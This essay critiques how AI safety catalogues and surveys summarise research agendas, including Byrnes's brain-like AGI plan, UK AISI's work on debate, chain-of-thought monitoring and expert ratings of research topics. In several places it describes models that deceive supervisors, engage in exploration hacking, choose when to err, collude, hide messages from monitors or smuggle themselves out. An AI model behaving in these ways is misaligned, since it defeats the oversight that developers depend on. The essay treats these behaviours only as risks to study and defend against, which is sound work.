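Byrnes (2025), in *My AGI safety research*, starts much earlier in the chain. He thinks human intelligence depends on one large learning algorithm, centred on the cortex, that is more powerful than a language model. Nobody knows how it works yet, but he expects someone to reverse-engineer it or invent something similar. The resulting AI would be more like the systems that learned to play Atari games and Go by trial and error than like today's chatbots. He guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach AGI, though he admits they haven't stopped yet. For readers who disagree, he also argues that nobody knows what form AGI will take,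 so some people should prepare for the less popular possibilities.

Byrnes then explains how an idea in a blog post could end up in an AI's source code. The developers of a brain-like AI will have to write a reward function, the part of the program that scores what the AI does. At first they can try something obvious, switch the system off when it misbehaves, and try again. Once the system is capable enough, this stops working and the failures become catastrophic. If the developers notice this in time, they might search the literature for a reward function that works at that level, and Byrnes wants them to find one.

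| Step or condition in Byrnes's plan | In the recorded theory of change? | Elsewhere in the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds AGI that learns as a brain does | No | Partly |
| Language models fall short of AGI, or at least might | No | No |
| Researchers work out how human social instincts operate | Yes | Yes |
| They turn the instincts into a reward function | Yes | No |
| The instincts still work in a system that doesn't live like a person | No | No |
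| Developers notice that trial and error is about to fail | No | No |
| They look for a solution in the published literature | No | No |

The recorded theory of change keeps only the two steps that Byrnes and his colleagues would carry out themselves. It leaves out everything that depends on AI developers, which is the part an outsider might doubt most. Byrnes himself doubts that companies will ever be under immediate economic pressure to do the most important alignment research, and he explains why in a post called "Reward Button Alignment". Arb Research lists the post as the first output in his entry, but readers would have to open it to learn that it bears on the theory of change.

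The compilers also make the plan sound more settled than it is. Byrnes describes two types of plan. The first gives the AI particular desires directly, such as wanting to follow the law. The second, the only one in the catalogue, builds something like human social instincts into the reward function. Byrnes argues that the second can work in principle because people have these instincts and at least a few people turn out wise and kind. But he writes that both types have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". His main worry about the second is that social instincts may have good effects only in a creature that thinks at human speed and lives among others of roughly equal power. He doubts that anyone could keep an AGI in those conditions for as long as it runs.

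In 2026 he aims to make progress on either a solution or a proof that there isn't one. The catalogue covers only a solution. A proof would need a different theory of change, presumably that people would hear about it and decide not to build such systems.

The mismatch may be partly because the compilers' 2025 summary reflects an older plan. It is very close to the main project in Byrnes's plan from the year before, *My AGI safety research* (2024), which was "reverse-engineering human social instincts". By 2025 he felt that more neuroscience would bring diminishing returns, so he spent the year trying to apply what he already knew to the alignment problem, which he found much harder. The compilers link to his 2025 plan as his agenda statement, but the sentence they quote in the theory of change doesn't seem to be in it and may come from something older. They also list two of his 2025 posts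 on reward functions under reinforcement learning safety instead of under his own agenda, even though he is proudest of this part of his year's work.

### The UK AI Security Institute's agenda

The recorded theory of change for asymptotic guarantees is that formal verification may be too hard, so researchers should strengthen safety cases by modelling the processes involved and proving that they would work in the limit.

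UK AISI's 2025 research agenda contains two routes to safety, and the first is mostly about recruiting people. The team turns an alignment proposal into a sketch of a safety case, with gaps where an argument or evidence is missing. It then tries to restate the gaps as well-defined problems in established fields, such as theoretical computer science, and to fund specialists who don't yet work on alignment. The team thinks there are already enough problems for ten times as many alignment theorists. The recorded statement includes none of this, though it is probably the part of the plan that a government body is best placed to carry out.

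The second route is to train AI systems to be honest. If this worked, people could ask them whether a proposed action would cause harm, and could use them for alignment research with less fear of sabotage. The team focuses on honesty partly because many of the ways a misaligned system could do great damage involve deception, and partly because honesty is easier to define than other goals. It notes that an honest AI doing research could still be wrong.

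Debate is the team's main example. A developer who wanted to rely on it would have to defend four claims:

- Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- The systems will behave similarly once they are in use.
- Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety.

A proof about what happens in the limit mainly supports the second claim. The first could fail through exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies during training, so training never rewards them. The systems would then not have learned to play the game as well as the proof assumes.

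The second claim also has problems, because in some versions of debate a dishonest system can quickly build an argument that an honest opponent would need exponentially longer to refute. For example, if building the argument took n² steps and refuting it took 2ⁿ, then for n = 50 the dishonest system would need 2,500 steps and the honest opponent more than a million billion. The team is working on a new form of debate meant to avoid this, and says it is far from being able to write a safety case based on asymptotic guarantees.

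The fourth claim is about the errors that remain. Learning theory would usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate. Suppose a system answers a million questions with ε = 0.001, which allows 1,000 errors, and a wrong answer would be disastrous on 100 of the questions. If the errors are random, the expected number of disastrous errors is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10 per cent. A system that could choose when to be wrong could get all 100 wrong and stay within the 1,000 errors allowed.

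Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, deal with this by limiting their sketch to a slightly superhuman system that a company uses internally to automate AI research. They argue that no single answer matters very much in that setting, as long as the system's environment is secure. The main safety case doesn't cover high-stakes uses, though they offer some ideas for extending the argument to them.

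| Step or condition in UK AISI's agenda | In the recorded theory of change? | Elsewhere in the entry? |
|---|---|---|
| Break proposals into safety-case sketches and find the gaps | Partly | No |
| Fund specialists from other fields to fill the gaps | No | The fields, but not the funding |
| Train AI systems to be honest | No | No |
| Use honest systems to check plans and do alignment research | No | No |
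| Prove that training works given enough resources | Yes | Yes |
| Show that real training gets close to that result | No | Yes |
| Prevent a system from choosing when to make its rare errors | No | No |
| Add evidence from tests of real models | No | No |

The compilers also give only half of the team's reason for the work. UK AISI writes that full formal verification may be too hard, but also that experiments on current models may be too weak as evidence about later ones. The guarantees are meant to be a middle option, used alongside tests of how models behave and what happens inside them. Readers of the catalogue could easily think that the team expects to rely on proofs alone.

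UK AISI has also listed three problems that alignment methods have to solve in combination. The first is rewarding good behaviour that people can't easily judge, the second is making sure that any remaining errors don't form a pattern that works against people's intentions, and the third is exploration and elicitation in training. Debate is an attempt to solve the first. Even if researchers proved everything they hope to about debate, they would still need help from other agendas, and the recorded theory of change omits this.

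As the critique in this entry, the compilers link to the agenda's own account of its weaknesses, which includes most of the missing conditions.

### Heuristic explanations

The entry on heuristic explanations covers the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose project on latent knowledge had one of the fullest entries in Larsen and Lifland's 2022 overview. The theory of change in the heuristic explanations entry is much more technical than most. The "current goalpost" is a method that predicts properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling does, with a certificate to prove it. The compilers write that if this works for properties that matter for safety, it should lead to automated alignment methods that people can read and that hold in the worst case.

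Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and counting how often a behaviour occurs. If the behaviour has probability p, N runs will produce about Np examples, and the typical error in the estimate, as a fraction of the true value, is about 1/√(Np). This works well for common behaviour. But if a behaviour occurs once in a billion runs, a million runs would give an expected count of 0.001, so the researchers would almost certainly see nothing and learn very little. A method based on the network's structure might estimate the risk without waiting for the behaviour to occur. Matching the accuracy of a million samples wouldn't be enough for that, which suggests that matching sampling is a step towards something more useful.

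The summary above the theory of change supplies the missing use, which is to predict when an unfamiliar input will lead to extreme behaviour. Neither text includes the condition that good explanations exist and that somebody can find them. Two of the five listed outputs have titles about a "computational no-coincidence" principle or conjecture, which is roughly the idea that a very surprising regularity in a computation has a reason that can be written down and checked. UK AISI lists settling this conjecture among ARC's open theory problems. If the conjecture is false, some dangerous behaviour might have no explanation for the method to find.

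The original purpose has also become hard to see. In Larsen's 2022 account, preventing deception was essential to Paul Christiano's plan. UK AISI describes ARC's target as approximately honesty. The 2025 theory of change mentions neither honesty nor deception. Arb Research covers those aims in a separate, cross-referenced entry on extracting latent knowledge, which names Christiano. ARC may have broadened its aims since 2022, but the division of the work between two entries could also explain the omission.

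The goalpost probably came from the researchers, since one of the outputs is a post by Eric Neyman called "Competing with sampling". The statement is therefore quite informative about what the group was trying to do next, but much less informative about how that would make anyone safer.

### What the companies say about their plans

Only three of the 2025 edition's five company profiles have a line for a "public alignment agenda".

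| Company | Public alignment agenda | Framework for managing risk | Outputs, by the compilers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "None", plus one researcher's personal views | Preparedness Framework | 13 |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | Frontier Safety Framework | 14 |
| Anthropic | Four links | Responsible Scaling Policy | 21 |
| xAI | No such line | Risk Management Framework | None listed |
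| Meta | No such line | Frontier AI Framework | 6 |

The compilers use "None" to mean that they found no document in which OpenAI explains how the parts of its alignment work fit together. They link to the views of Boaz Barak, an OpenAI researcher, but make clear that these are his own. OpenAI's outputs do include work on monitoring a model's reasoning and on training models not to scheme, and Arb Research notes that much of the company's public safety work now appears in the long "system cards" it releases with its models.

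They also suggest why there might be no such document. They write that it is hard to treat OpenAI as a single agent, and they quote its chief executive, Sam Altman, on how rarely he gets to decide what anyone works on. He says researchers are "going to work on what they're going to work on". If this is accurate, there are probably several theories of change inside the company, and none of them belongs to OpenAI as a whole.

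DeepMind was in a similar position in 2022, when Rohin Shah told Larsen and Lifland that its safety teams had no single agenda. In the 2025 profile, the compilers cite one document for the whole company, with Shah as first author, but don't summarise its argument. They list teams working on amplified oversight (helping people supervise systems that outperform them at a task), interpretability, automated alignment research, dangerous capabilities, loss of control, and mitigations such as refusal training and banning accounts. The list gives an idea of the approach, but readers would still need the document to learn which harms DeepMind expects each activity to prevent.

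The compilers give four links for Anthropic, labelled "directions", "bumpers", "checklist" and "an old vague view". The first is probably the company's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, which they also list among its outputs. A list of recommended research falls short of a theory of change, because people can agree that a question is worth studying and still disagree about what to do with the answer. The compilers don't say which of the four best represents the company's current thinking.

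The missing lines for xAI and Meta are harder to interpret than OpenAI's "None". The compilers may have looked for an agenda and found nothing, or decided that the heading didn't apply. They describe xAI's safety teams as nominally focused on misuse, and Meta's safety work as "integrated into" its research on capabilities. All five companies have a risk framework, but these frameworks mainly describe what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, and don't have to explain how anyone will align the model.

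These profiles cover the year to 30 November 2025 and go out of date faster than most of the catalogue. In late 2026, "None" for OpenAI is evidence of what the company had published by the end of 2025. The best place to check any company's current position is its own publications.

### Known errors

The most serious known errors in the 2025 edition are in the entry for AE Studio, which found three invented paper titles and a placeholder critique there. The paper titles linked to real work, but the critique, whose title was also invented, had an address containing the words "example-critique". AE Studio suggested in a comment on the post that a language model had made up the titles and nobody had noticed.

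Arb Research has since corrected the entry. It now lists the three real papers that AE Studio named in the comment, and the critique line is blank. Readers can't tell whether the compilers looked for a real critique and found none, or just deleted the false one. AE Studio did not object to the theory of change. The company may have been happy with it, or may not have given the rest of the entry much thought after finding four invented titles.

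The entry on synthetic data, meaning training material that AI systems generate, still contains errors. In it, the compilers credit a paper on inoculation prompting to Said Boulite and colleagues, but in the entry on inoculation prompting they credit the same paper to Nevan Wichers and colleagues. They also credit "Unsupervised Elicitation" to Haotian Jiang and colleagues in one place and to Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in another. Wichers and Wen are both in the synthetic data entry's list of researchers, so the mistakes are probably in its list of papers.

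The entry lists eight people and eight papers, but none of the eight people is named as an author of any of the papers. Some could be among the unnamed co-authors, but it would be odd if all of them were. The compilers, or the software they used to collect authors' names, probably introduced an error into the list.

Other inconsistencies are milder. The compilers credit a paper on auditing agents to Sam Marks and colleagues in one entry and to Trenton Bricken and colleagues in another. Both could be right if Marks and Bricken are co-authors. The list of 57 outputs on red-teaming includes at least two items twice. "Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic" is the first paper listed under steering, although steering should leave a model's weights unchanged.

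The post also still lists the same ten names under both pragmatic interpretability and "Other interpretability". Seven of the ten are credited with work only under "Other", two only under "Pragmatic", and one, Sam Marks, under both. Anyone using the lists to find supporters of the pragmatic approach would get at least some of the wrong people.

None of these mistakes is in a theory-of-change statement, but they are a reason to trust those statements less. Some titles or authors were wrong even though they are easy to check, and a theory of change is much harder to check because there is often no original to compare it with.

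### What the compilers' checks can catch

The compilers have a reasonable reply to most of this. They call the review shallow, they asked researchers to check the draft, and they correct mistakes that readers report. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, they also contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed to have produced nothing that year, in case they had missed something. They warn that leaving out a paper or a researcher is not strong evidence that the work is irrelevant.

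These checks catch omissions well because the person left out has a reason to complain. This is how Byrnes got his entry back in the 2024 edition. AE Studio also had a reason to notice that its papers had the wrong names.

They are less good at catching mistakes that don't affect anyone in particular. No one leads the work on synthetic data, and a researcher who read only the inoculation prompting entry would have found Wichers's name where it should be. Someone has to compare the two entries to see the problem. Even a knowledgeable reviewer can miss such mistakes. Neel Nanda is the first person thanked in the 2025 edition, and his name is on both of the identical interpretability lists.

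The checks also cover the entries unevenly. Of the people named in the three entries compared above, Arb Research thanks only Byrnes by name. The acknowledgements end with "and others", so someone from UK AISI or ARC may also have helped. But Byrnes's entry, like UK AISI's, leaves out the developers who would use the work, so a researcher's involvement doesn't guarantee a complete theory of change.

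A researcher who reads a two-line summary is likely to check whether it is wrong, and would probably find no error in either of the statements compared here with the researchers' own documents, since Byrnes does want to adapt human social instincts and UK AISI does want proofs about the limit. To find out what is missing, the compilers would have to ask each group more specific questions, such as who has to use the results and what would make the plan fail. Byrnes and UK AISI had already answered much of this in public documents that the compilers linked to.

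## Maps that sort research by problem or priority

A catalogue entry starts with an agenda and explains where it should lead. Some maps instead start with a list of problems or priorities and file research under them. These maps usually show which harm a piece of research concerns, information that many theory-of-change statements omit, but they seldom explain how the research would prevent that harm.

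### Dalrymple's problems and his answers

The Shallow Review takes its "orthodox problems" from the post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* (2023). In it, Dalrymple names 13 problems and explains how his own plan, Safeguarded AI, would solve each one if the plan turned out to be feasible. The plan keeps a powerful AI confined, and people accept only its proposals that provably meet a safety specification.

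The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety uses Dalrymple's list of problems but leaves out the answers. For each agenda, the compilers guessed which problems it would affect if it succeeded. The table shows how many agendas the review listed for each problem in 2025, alongside Dalrymple's answer. A "pivotal process" is a course of action that would be enough to prevent an AI catastrophe.

| Problem | Agendas | Dalrymple's answer |
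|---|---|---|
| Human values are fragile and hard to specify | 24 | Specify the absence of catastrophe, plus a few limited tasks such as supplying clean water |
| An agent with goals tends to resist correction | 6 | Build in a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button |
| Pivotal processes require dangerous capabilities | 1 | Accept this, and negotiate the objectives internationally |
| Goals learned in training go wrong in new situations | 29 | Prove an upper limit on the probability of failure |
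| Agents with very different goals all seek power and survival | 8 | Set tasks with a capped score and a short time limit |
| Pivotal processes probably need plans too complex to understand | 0 | Let people check the specification and software check the plan |
| A superintelligence can fool human supervisors | 26 | Audit formal specifications instead of judging how a plan looks |
| A superintelligence can hack software supervisors | 13 | Formally verify the computing environment before training |
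| People can't be full parties to a deal over values between superintelligences | 3 | Keep the systems confined, so that people don't need such a deal |
| Humanlike minds are not necessarily safe | 3 | Don't rely on humanlike minds |
| Someone else will deploy an unsafe superintelligence first | 3 | Limit and monitor computing power worldwide |
| A confined AI might smuggle itself out | 8 | Limit the complexity of its plans and control access to the hardware |
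| Pivotal processes should be fair to everyone | 4 | Bargain over the differing specifications of all stakeholders |

An agenda can have several labels. Three problems (misgeneralised goals, fooled supervisors and fragile values) account for 79 of the 128 labels applied, or 62 per cent.

Low counts don't reliably show that a problem is neglected. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* left out the problem of incomprehensible plans because that problem was largely outside its scope, and the 2025 count is probably zero for the same reason. Several of Dalrymple's other answers depend on international agreements, which policy researchers study and the review excludes. The counts don't measure effort either, since a large agenda such as safeguards counts the same as a tiny one such as the learning-theoretic agenda.

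Agendas with opposite plans can also share a label. Guaranteed-safe AI, natural abstractions and the learning-theoretic agenda all have the label about a deal over values. Dalrymple, a researcher listed under guaranteed-safe AI, wants to avoid any such deal. Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda aims to translate between people's and AIs' views of the world, which might make a deal possible.

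Arb Research gives guaranteed-safe AI five of the 13 labels, although Dalrymple's version has an answer to every problem. One missing label is the hacking of software supervisors, which he would prevent with the same formal methods he uses elsewhere. Other researchers in the agenda may promise less, but the labels don't show how much Dalrymple thinks the approach could do.

None of the 13 problems is plainly about people misusing AI. In what appears to be a reply to a reader, Dalrymple puts misuse of a superintelligence under "someone else will deploy unsafe superintelligence first". The compilers apply that label to harm reduction for open weights but not to unlearning, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model. The statement on unlearning begins with knowledge of virology and hacking, but the problems listed for it are hacked supervisors, an AI that smuggles itself out, and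 humanlike minds. Anyone who searches by problem for research on misuse would therefore miss unlearning.

The labels also have no place for work that helps indirectly. Alex Altair, who had the compilers change his labels in 2024, explained that his research was not meant to solve most of these problems but to describe them formally, so that other agendas could avoid, postpone or solve them. A problem label cannot show what such work produces or who would use it.

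### Target case and broad approach

The review's other two labels come from Richard Ngo, who was trying to avoid sorting research by its effects. Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that these effects are too hard to predict. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more obedient but also more capable. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good, because they disagree about how difficult alignment is.

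He therefore sorted research by its focus and method, with these examples:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
| Behaviourist science | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Cognitivist science | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

The columns of Ngo's grid range from improving a model's typical performance to preventing rare but terrible behaviour, especially when the model expects nobody to notice. The rows separate making systems work, studying what they do, and studying what happens inside them. Ngo defines alignment research as work near the bottom right corner and capabilities research as work near the top left. He calls the exact placement of each field "inherently subjective".

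The compilers changed the meaning of Ngo's columns, so that "target case" describes how hard alignment turns out to be instead of how rare the bad behaviour is. Their explanation of the labels calls Ngo's average case "optimistic", but the entries use "average", so a reader who looks up "average" in the explanation won't find it. Under "broad approach", they add mathematics and philosophy to Ngo's three rows.

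At least ten entries in the 2025 post, including safeguards and data filtering, are labelled "engineering" and "average". In Ngo's grid, the cell with those labels contains scaling (making models larger), which he considers a central example of capabilities research. The compilers presumably mean only that these agendas suit a world where alignment is fairly easy, but a reader who looks up the labels in Ngo's post could wrongly conclude that the agendas are being classed as capabilities research.

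The compilers' version is more useful than Ngo's for understanding a theory of change because it includes assumptions. Arb Research's definition of the optimistic case shares at least three assumptions with the general statement on iterative alignment and adds others, such as that models pursue only short-term goals. The "average" label therefore connects many agendas to assumptions that their own statements don't mention, though the labels are guesses and the researchers may not share those assumptions.

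Another researcher, replying to Ngo, objected that it isn't clear what is being averaged. They preferred to separate "fragile" methods, which work if people can tolerate failures and fix the system after each one, from "robust" methods, which people need if they can't tolerate even one. This distinction would be helpful in a catalogue. Iterative alignment is fragile, while Steven Byrnes is looking for a robust method because he expects trial and error to stop working.

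### The labels on chain-of-thought monitoring

The entry on chain-of-thought monitoring has one of the review's fullest statements of a theory of change, so it is a good test of what the labels add. The compilers label it "engineering" and "average", and list three problems it addresses, which are that an AI could fool its human supervisors, hack its software supervisors, or smuggle itself out.

The problem labels describe a more extreme danger than the statement does. The statement mentions misalignment, scheming and reward hacking, all of which researchers can look for in today's models, while the labels refer to a superintelligence and an escape. The "average" label mostly repeats a condition from the statement, since faithful written reasoning is also part of the compilers' optimistic case.

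The labels also conflict with each other. The full name of the escape problem includes steganography (hiding messages in innocent-looking output), which the compilers list as a feature of the worst case. The agenda is aimed at a case where models don't hide messages, but the compilers expect it to help with a problem that partly consists of hidden messages. They could argue that a monitor would catch clumsy early attempts, but a label is too short to explain that.

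None of the labels covers what a company should do after the monitor finds something, which is also the main thing missing from the statement. The "Engineering" label describes how the researchers work but doesn't explain how anyone would use the result.

### The Singapore Consensus

Governments and companies also make maps of this kind, usually to influence funding. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were two of the three lead writers of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in July after a meeting in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. The meeting had more than 100 participants from 13 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, staff of government safety institutes, academics and people from civil society. All of them contributed as individuals.

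The writers combined proposals from the International AI Safety Report and other priority lists, then revised the draft over several rounds of comments. They describe the result as points of broad agreement but don't report votes, so readers can't tell how many participants supported each priority.

The report has four research areas:

- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is.
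- Development covers how to specify, build and verify a trustworthy system.
- Control covers monitoring a system after its creation and intervening when necessary.
- Societal resilience prepares society for the failures and misuse that still happen.

Societal resilience became a separate area in 2026 because incidents were increasing despite efforts to prevent them.

A separate guide for policymakers regroups the priorities under seven policy areas: cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, open-weight models, and loss of control. For each area, it describes what is at stake and lists the research the experts consider most urgent. It doesn't rank the areas or the priorities within them.

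Some priorities briefly explain how the research would reduce risk. One priority under cyber misuse is to develop ways to monitor groups of AI agents so that people can detect and shut down coordinated attacks. This covers the product, its use and the harm it would prevent, but not who would do the monitoring. Other priorities are closer to research topics. The guide calls for "harder cyber capability evaluations" that keep pace with the best models, but it doesn't explain what anyone should do with the results.

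The main report fills part of that gap. Its section on risk assessment explains that developers use test results to determine whether a system has crossed a threshold that requires action and to decide whether to deploy it. Casper and Mindermann point out that regulations and company commitments already require such assessments. Together, these points show who would use the research and why, which most of the Shallow Review's statements do not.

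The writers also pay more attention to adoption. For child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and name standardisation and adoption among the main obstacles. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. They suggest that competing companies could share filters for harmful training data, because no developer benefits from training on material such as weapons protocols. Their report doesn't cover AI policy research, so they don't explain how governments should create the other incentives.

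### One method on three maps

Several maps include filtering harmful material out of training data, but under different headings. The Shallow Review lists it as addressing fragile values and misgeneralised goals. The Singapore Consensus puts it under biological and chemical security, child safety, and open-weight models. The Shallow Review's theory of change for filtering is to stop a model from learning dangerous knowledge, which fits the Singapore Consensus's headings much better than the problems the Shallow Review lists.

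In 2025, a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted a taxonomy of 27 topics in technical safety and four related ones, such as fairness. Some topics are problems, such as the failures that strong optimisation can cause, while others are methods, such as formal verification, or tools, such as benchmarks. Datasets come under "data management", where the aim is to ensure quality, legality and diversity. The one-line description mentions no danger from AI.

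The author calls the taxonomy a rough attempt, probably biased towards the areas they know best. It covers some areas that the Shallow Review mostly leaves out, including privacy and model theft. But it has no heading for a theory of change, and most descriptions cover only what the research does. For instance, the entry on scalable oversight describes it as ensuring alignment when people can't directly evaluate a model's outputs, and lists debate and weak-to-strong generalisation as examples. A newcomer could use the taxonomy to find a topic to study, but would need another source to learn why debate might work.

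### Techniques that fail together

Many researchers no longer expect one method to make AI safe. The Singapore Consensus follows a "defence in depth" model, in which several protections back each other up. The Shallow Review similarly describes activation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, as an attempt to "add one more layer of defence to our bundle of partial alignment methods". An extra layer helps only if it doesn't fail under the same conditions as the others.

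*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026), presented at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, examines how far alignment techniques share these conditions. Dung and Mai illustrate the issue with ten protections that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1. If some condition with a 1 per cent chance of occurring defeated all ten, the total risk would be at least 1 per cent, a hundred million times the independent figure.

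The paper compares seven techniques, including RLHF and debate. In AI feedback, a model instead of a person rates outputs, following written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In iterated amplification, a person splits a task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and developers then train a stronger AI on the combined result. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposal for systems that only make predictions.

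The authors check each technique against seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing:

- Safety tax: developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique in money or lost performance.
- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models start pretending to be aligned early in development.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people supervising them.
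- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow bad task makes a model bad in general.
- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalisation: lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways.

"Yes" in the table means that the technique is vulnerable, and a question mark means that the authors consider it unclear.

| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation | Generalisation |
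|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | ? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | ? | No | ? | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

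The paper gives a reason for each judgment. Debate is vulnerable to extreme capability because it needs a human judge, and people might eventually be as unable to follow an argument between AIs as gorillas are to follow one between people. Representation engineering is vulnerable to early deception because developers apply it after the model has acquired its abilities, which may by then include deceiving them.

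The three cheapest methods that rely on feedback share almost all their failure modes, so using them together adds little protection. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but companies would be reluctant to pay for them. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to pursue them. They also recommend combining debate with representation engineering, because dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode they share in the table.

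This pairing is weaker than it looks. Adding a technique that needs few resources doesn't reduce the resources that debate needs, and a technique can be immune to collusion without being strong enough to keep a system safe on its own. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has shown debate working in a leading model, and that it may be hard to combine with current training.

The coding is also rough. The authors call it exploratory, and the table disagrees with their text in places. According to the text, extreme capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, and iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. Counting deception and collusion would double the number of failure modes for iterated amplification from two to four. The paper also leaves out monitoring and evaluations, so it can't show whether safeguards or chain-of-thought monitoring would fail at the same time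 as the training methods.

Even so, the table adds information missing from the recorded theories of change. Five of the techniques correspond closely to entries in the 2025 Shallow Review: RLHF (under iterative alignment), weak-to-strong generalisation, debate, representation engineering (under activation engineering) and Scientist AI. The table has 19 "yes" judgments for these five, but the review's theories of change mention only three or four of those conditions. Two or three are among the assumptions for iterative alignment, and one is in the entry on weak-to-strong generalisation, where researchers check whether their methods fail as capabilities increase.

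Dung and Mai check debate and weak-to-strong generalisation against the same list of failure modes, and find that all five that apply to debate also apply to weak-to-strong generalisation. In the catalogue, the two agendas seem to have little in common, and neither statement includes the condition that judging work must be easier than doing it. If Dung and Mai are right, a funder who supported weak-to-strong generalisation in case debate failed would have very little protection against that failure.

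## Surveys that ask researchers about their work and its promise

Survey designers could collect researchers' own statements of why their work matters, which catalogues only summarise. They have mostly asked how promising different kinds of research are, a question that is easier to answer and whose answers are easier to count.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked how an AI catastrophe would be most likely to happen. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on a survey of alignment researchers' views and personalities, conducted for AE Studio, the company behind "Neglected Approaches". *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), conducted for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had experts rate 105 research topics. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) used long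 interviews instead of a questionnaire.

| Survey | Dates | Respondents | Recruitment | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke and colleagues | August 2020 | 75 | Invitations to 135 safety and governance researchers | 56% |
| McLean | March 2023 to February 2024 | 17 | Experts chosen for variety, seniority and availability | Not given |
| Berg and colleagues | Early 2024 | About 125 | An open call, almost entirely through LessWrong | Unknown, as anyone could answer |
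| O'Brien and colleagues | December 2024 to March 2025 | 53 | Invitations to 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers on the topics | 10.3% |

O'Brien and colleagues print their response rate as 10.6 per cent, but 53 out of 515 is 10.3.

None of the four surveys asked respondents how their own work reduces risk. McLean came closest by asking respondents for the theory of change of the research direction they thought would help most.

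### What a rating leaves out

O'Brien and colleagues asked respondents to choose the categories that matched their expertise and, for each topic in them, rate their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statement on importance was that solving the topic's main problems and "implementing the resulting solutions" would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The statement on tractability was that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress on those problems. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

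Ten people rated debate, giving it an average of 4.1 for importance and 3.5 for tractability. Its promise score is therefore 4.1 × 3.5 = 14.35, which puts it 32nd of the 76 topics with enough ratings to rank.

Respondents judge the importance of debate on the assumption that researchers have already solved its problems and somebody has put the solutions to use. They don't have to know who would use the solutions or what would persuade those people to do so. The tractability statement doesn't cover adoption either, because it concerns progress in the research. A topic could score 25 out of 25 even if every respondent expected AI companies to ignore the results.

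Respondents can also agree with the statement for different reasons. One may hope, like UK AISI, that debate will train AI systems to be honest, while another may want it to help people find errors in AI-written code. Both would tick "agree", but different evidence would change their minds.

In McLean's interviews, mechanistic interpretability was the most popular research direction, with six people in favour and two against. Neel Nanda called it "big if true". Evan Hubinger thought it essential because he saw no other way to rule out deception completely. If researchers learned that they could only ever understand parts of a network, Hubinger's argument would be seriously weakened, but partial understanding could still help investigate accidents, another use on McLean's list.

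Low and middling scores are just as hard to interpret. In O'Brien's survey, seven people gave "feature and circuit analysis", a topic close to reverse engineering, an average importance of 3.43. They were split, although the average alone could suggest mild approval. The reported variance was 2.95, and seven whole-number ratings can have that average and variance only if nobody chose the neutral option. Four or five people must have agreed that the topic was important, and two or three must have disagreed. The sceptics may have thought that researchers would never find the circuits, or that finding them wouldn't prevent any harm, but the ratings don't distinguish between these reasons.

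### What researchers rated highly

In O'Brien's survey, forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models get larger had the highest promise score, 21.25. Testing whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, and testing for deception and scheming came third. Nine of the top 15 topics concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. Theoretical work on how neural networks learn came near the bottom.

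The exact order of the topics means little. Only three people rated the importance of the top topic, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 4, the topic would have scored 19.83 and come third. The paper says that each of the 15 topics on its main list averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two fall short on tractability, with 3.86 and 3.5. It describes the results as directional, which seems right. The general preference for evaluation is more reliable than any single topic's rank, since it also appears among topics with 14 or more ratings.

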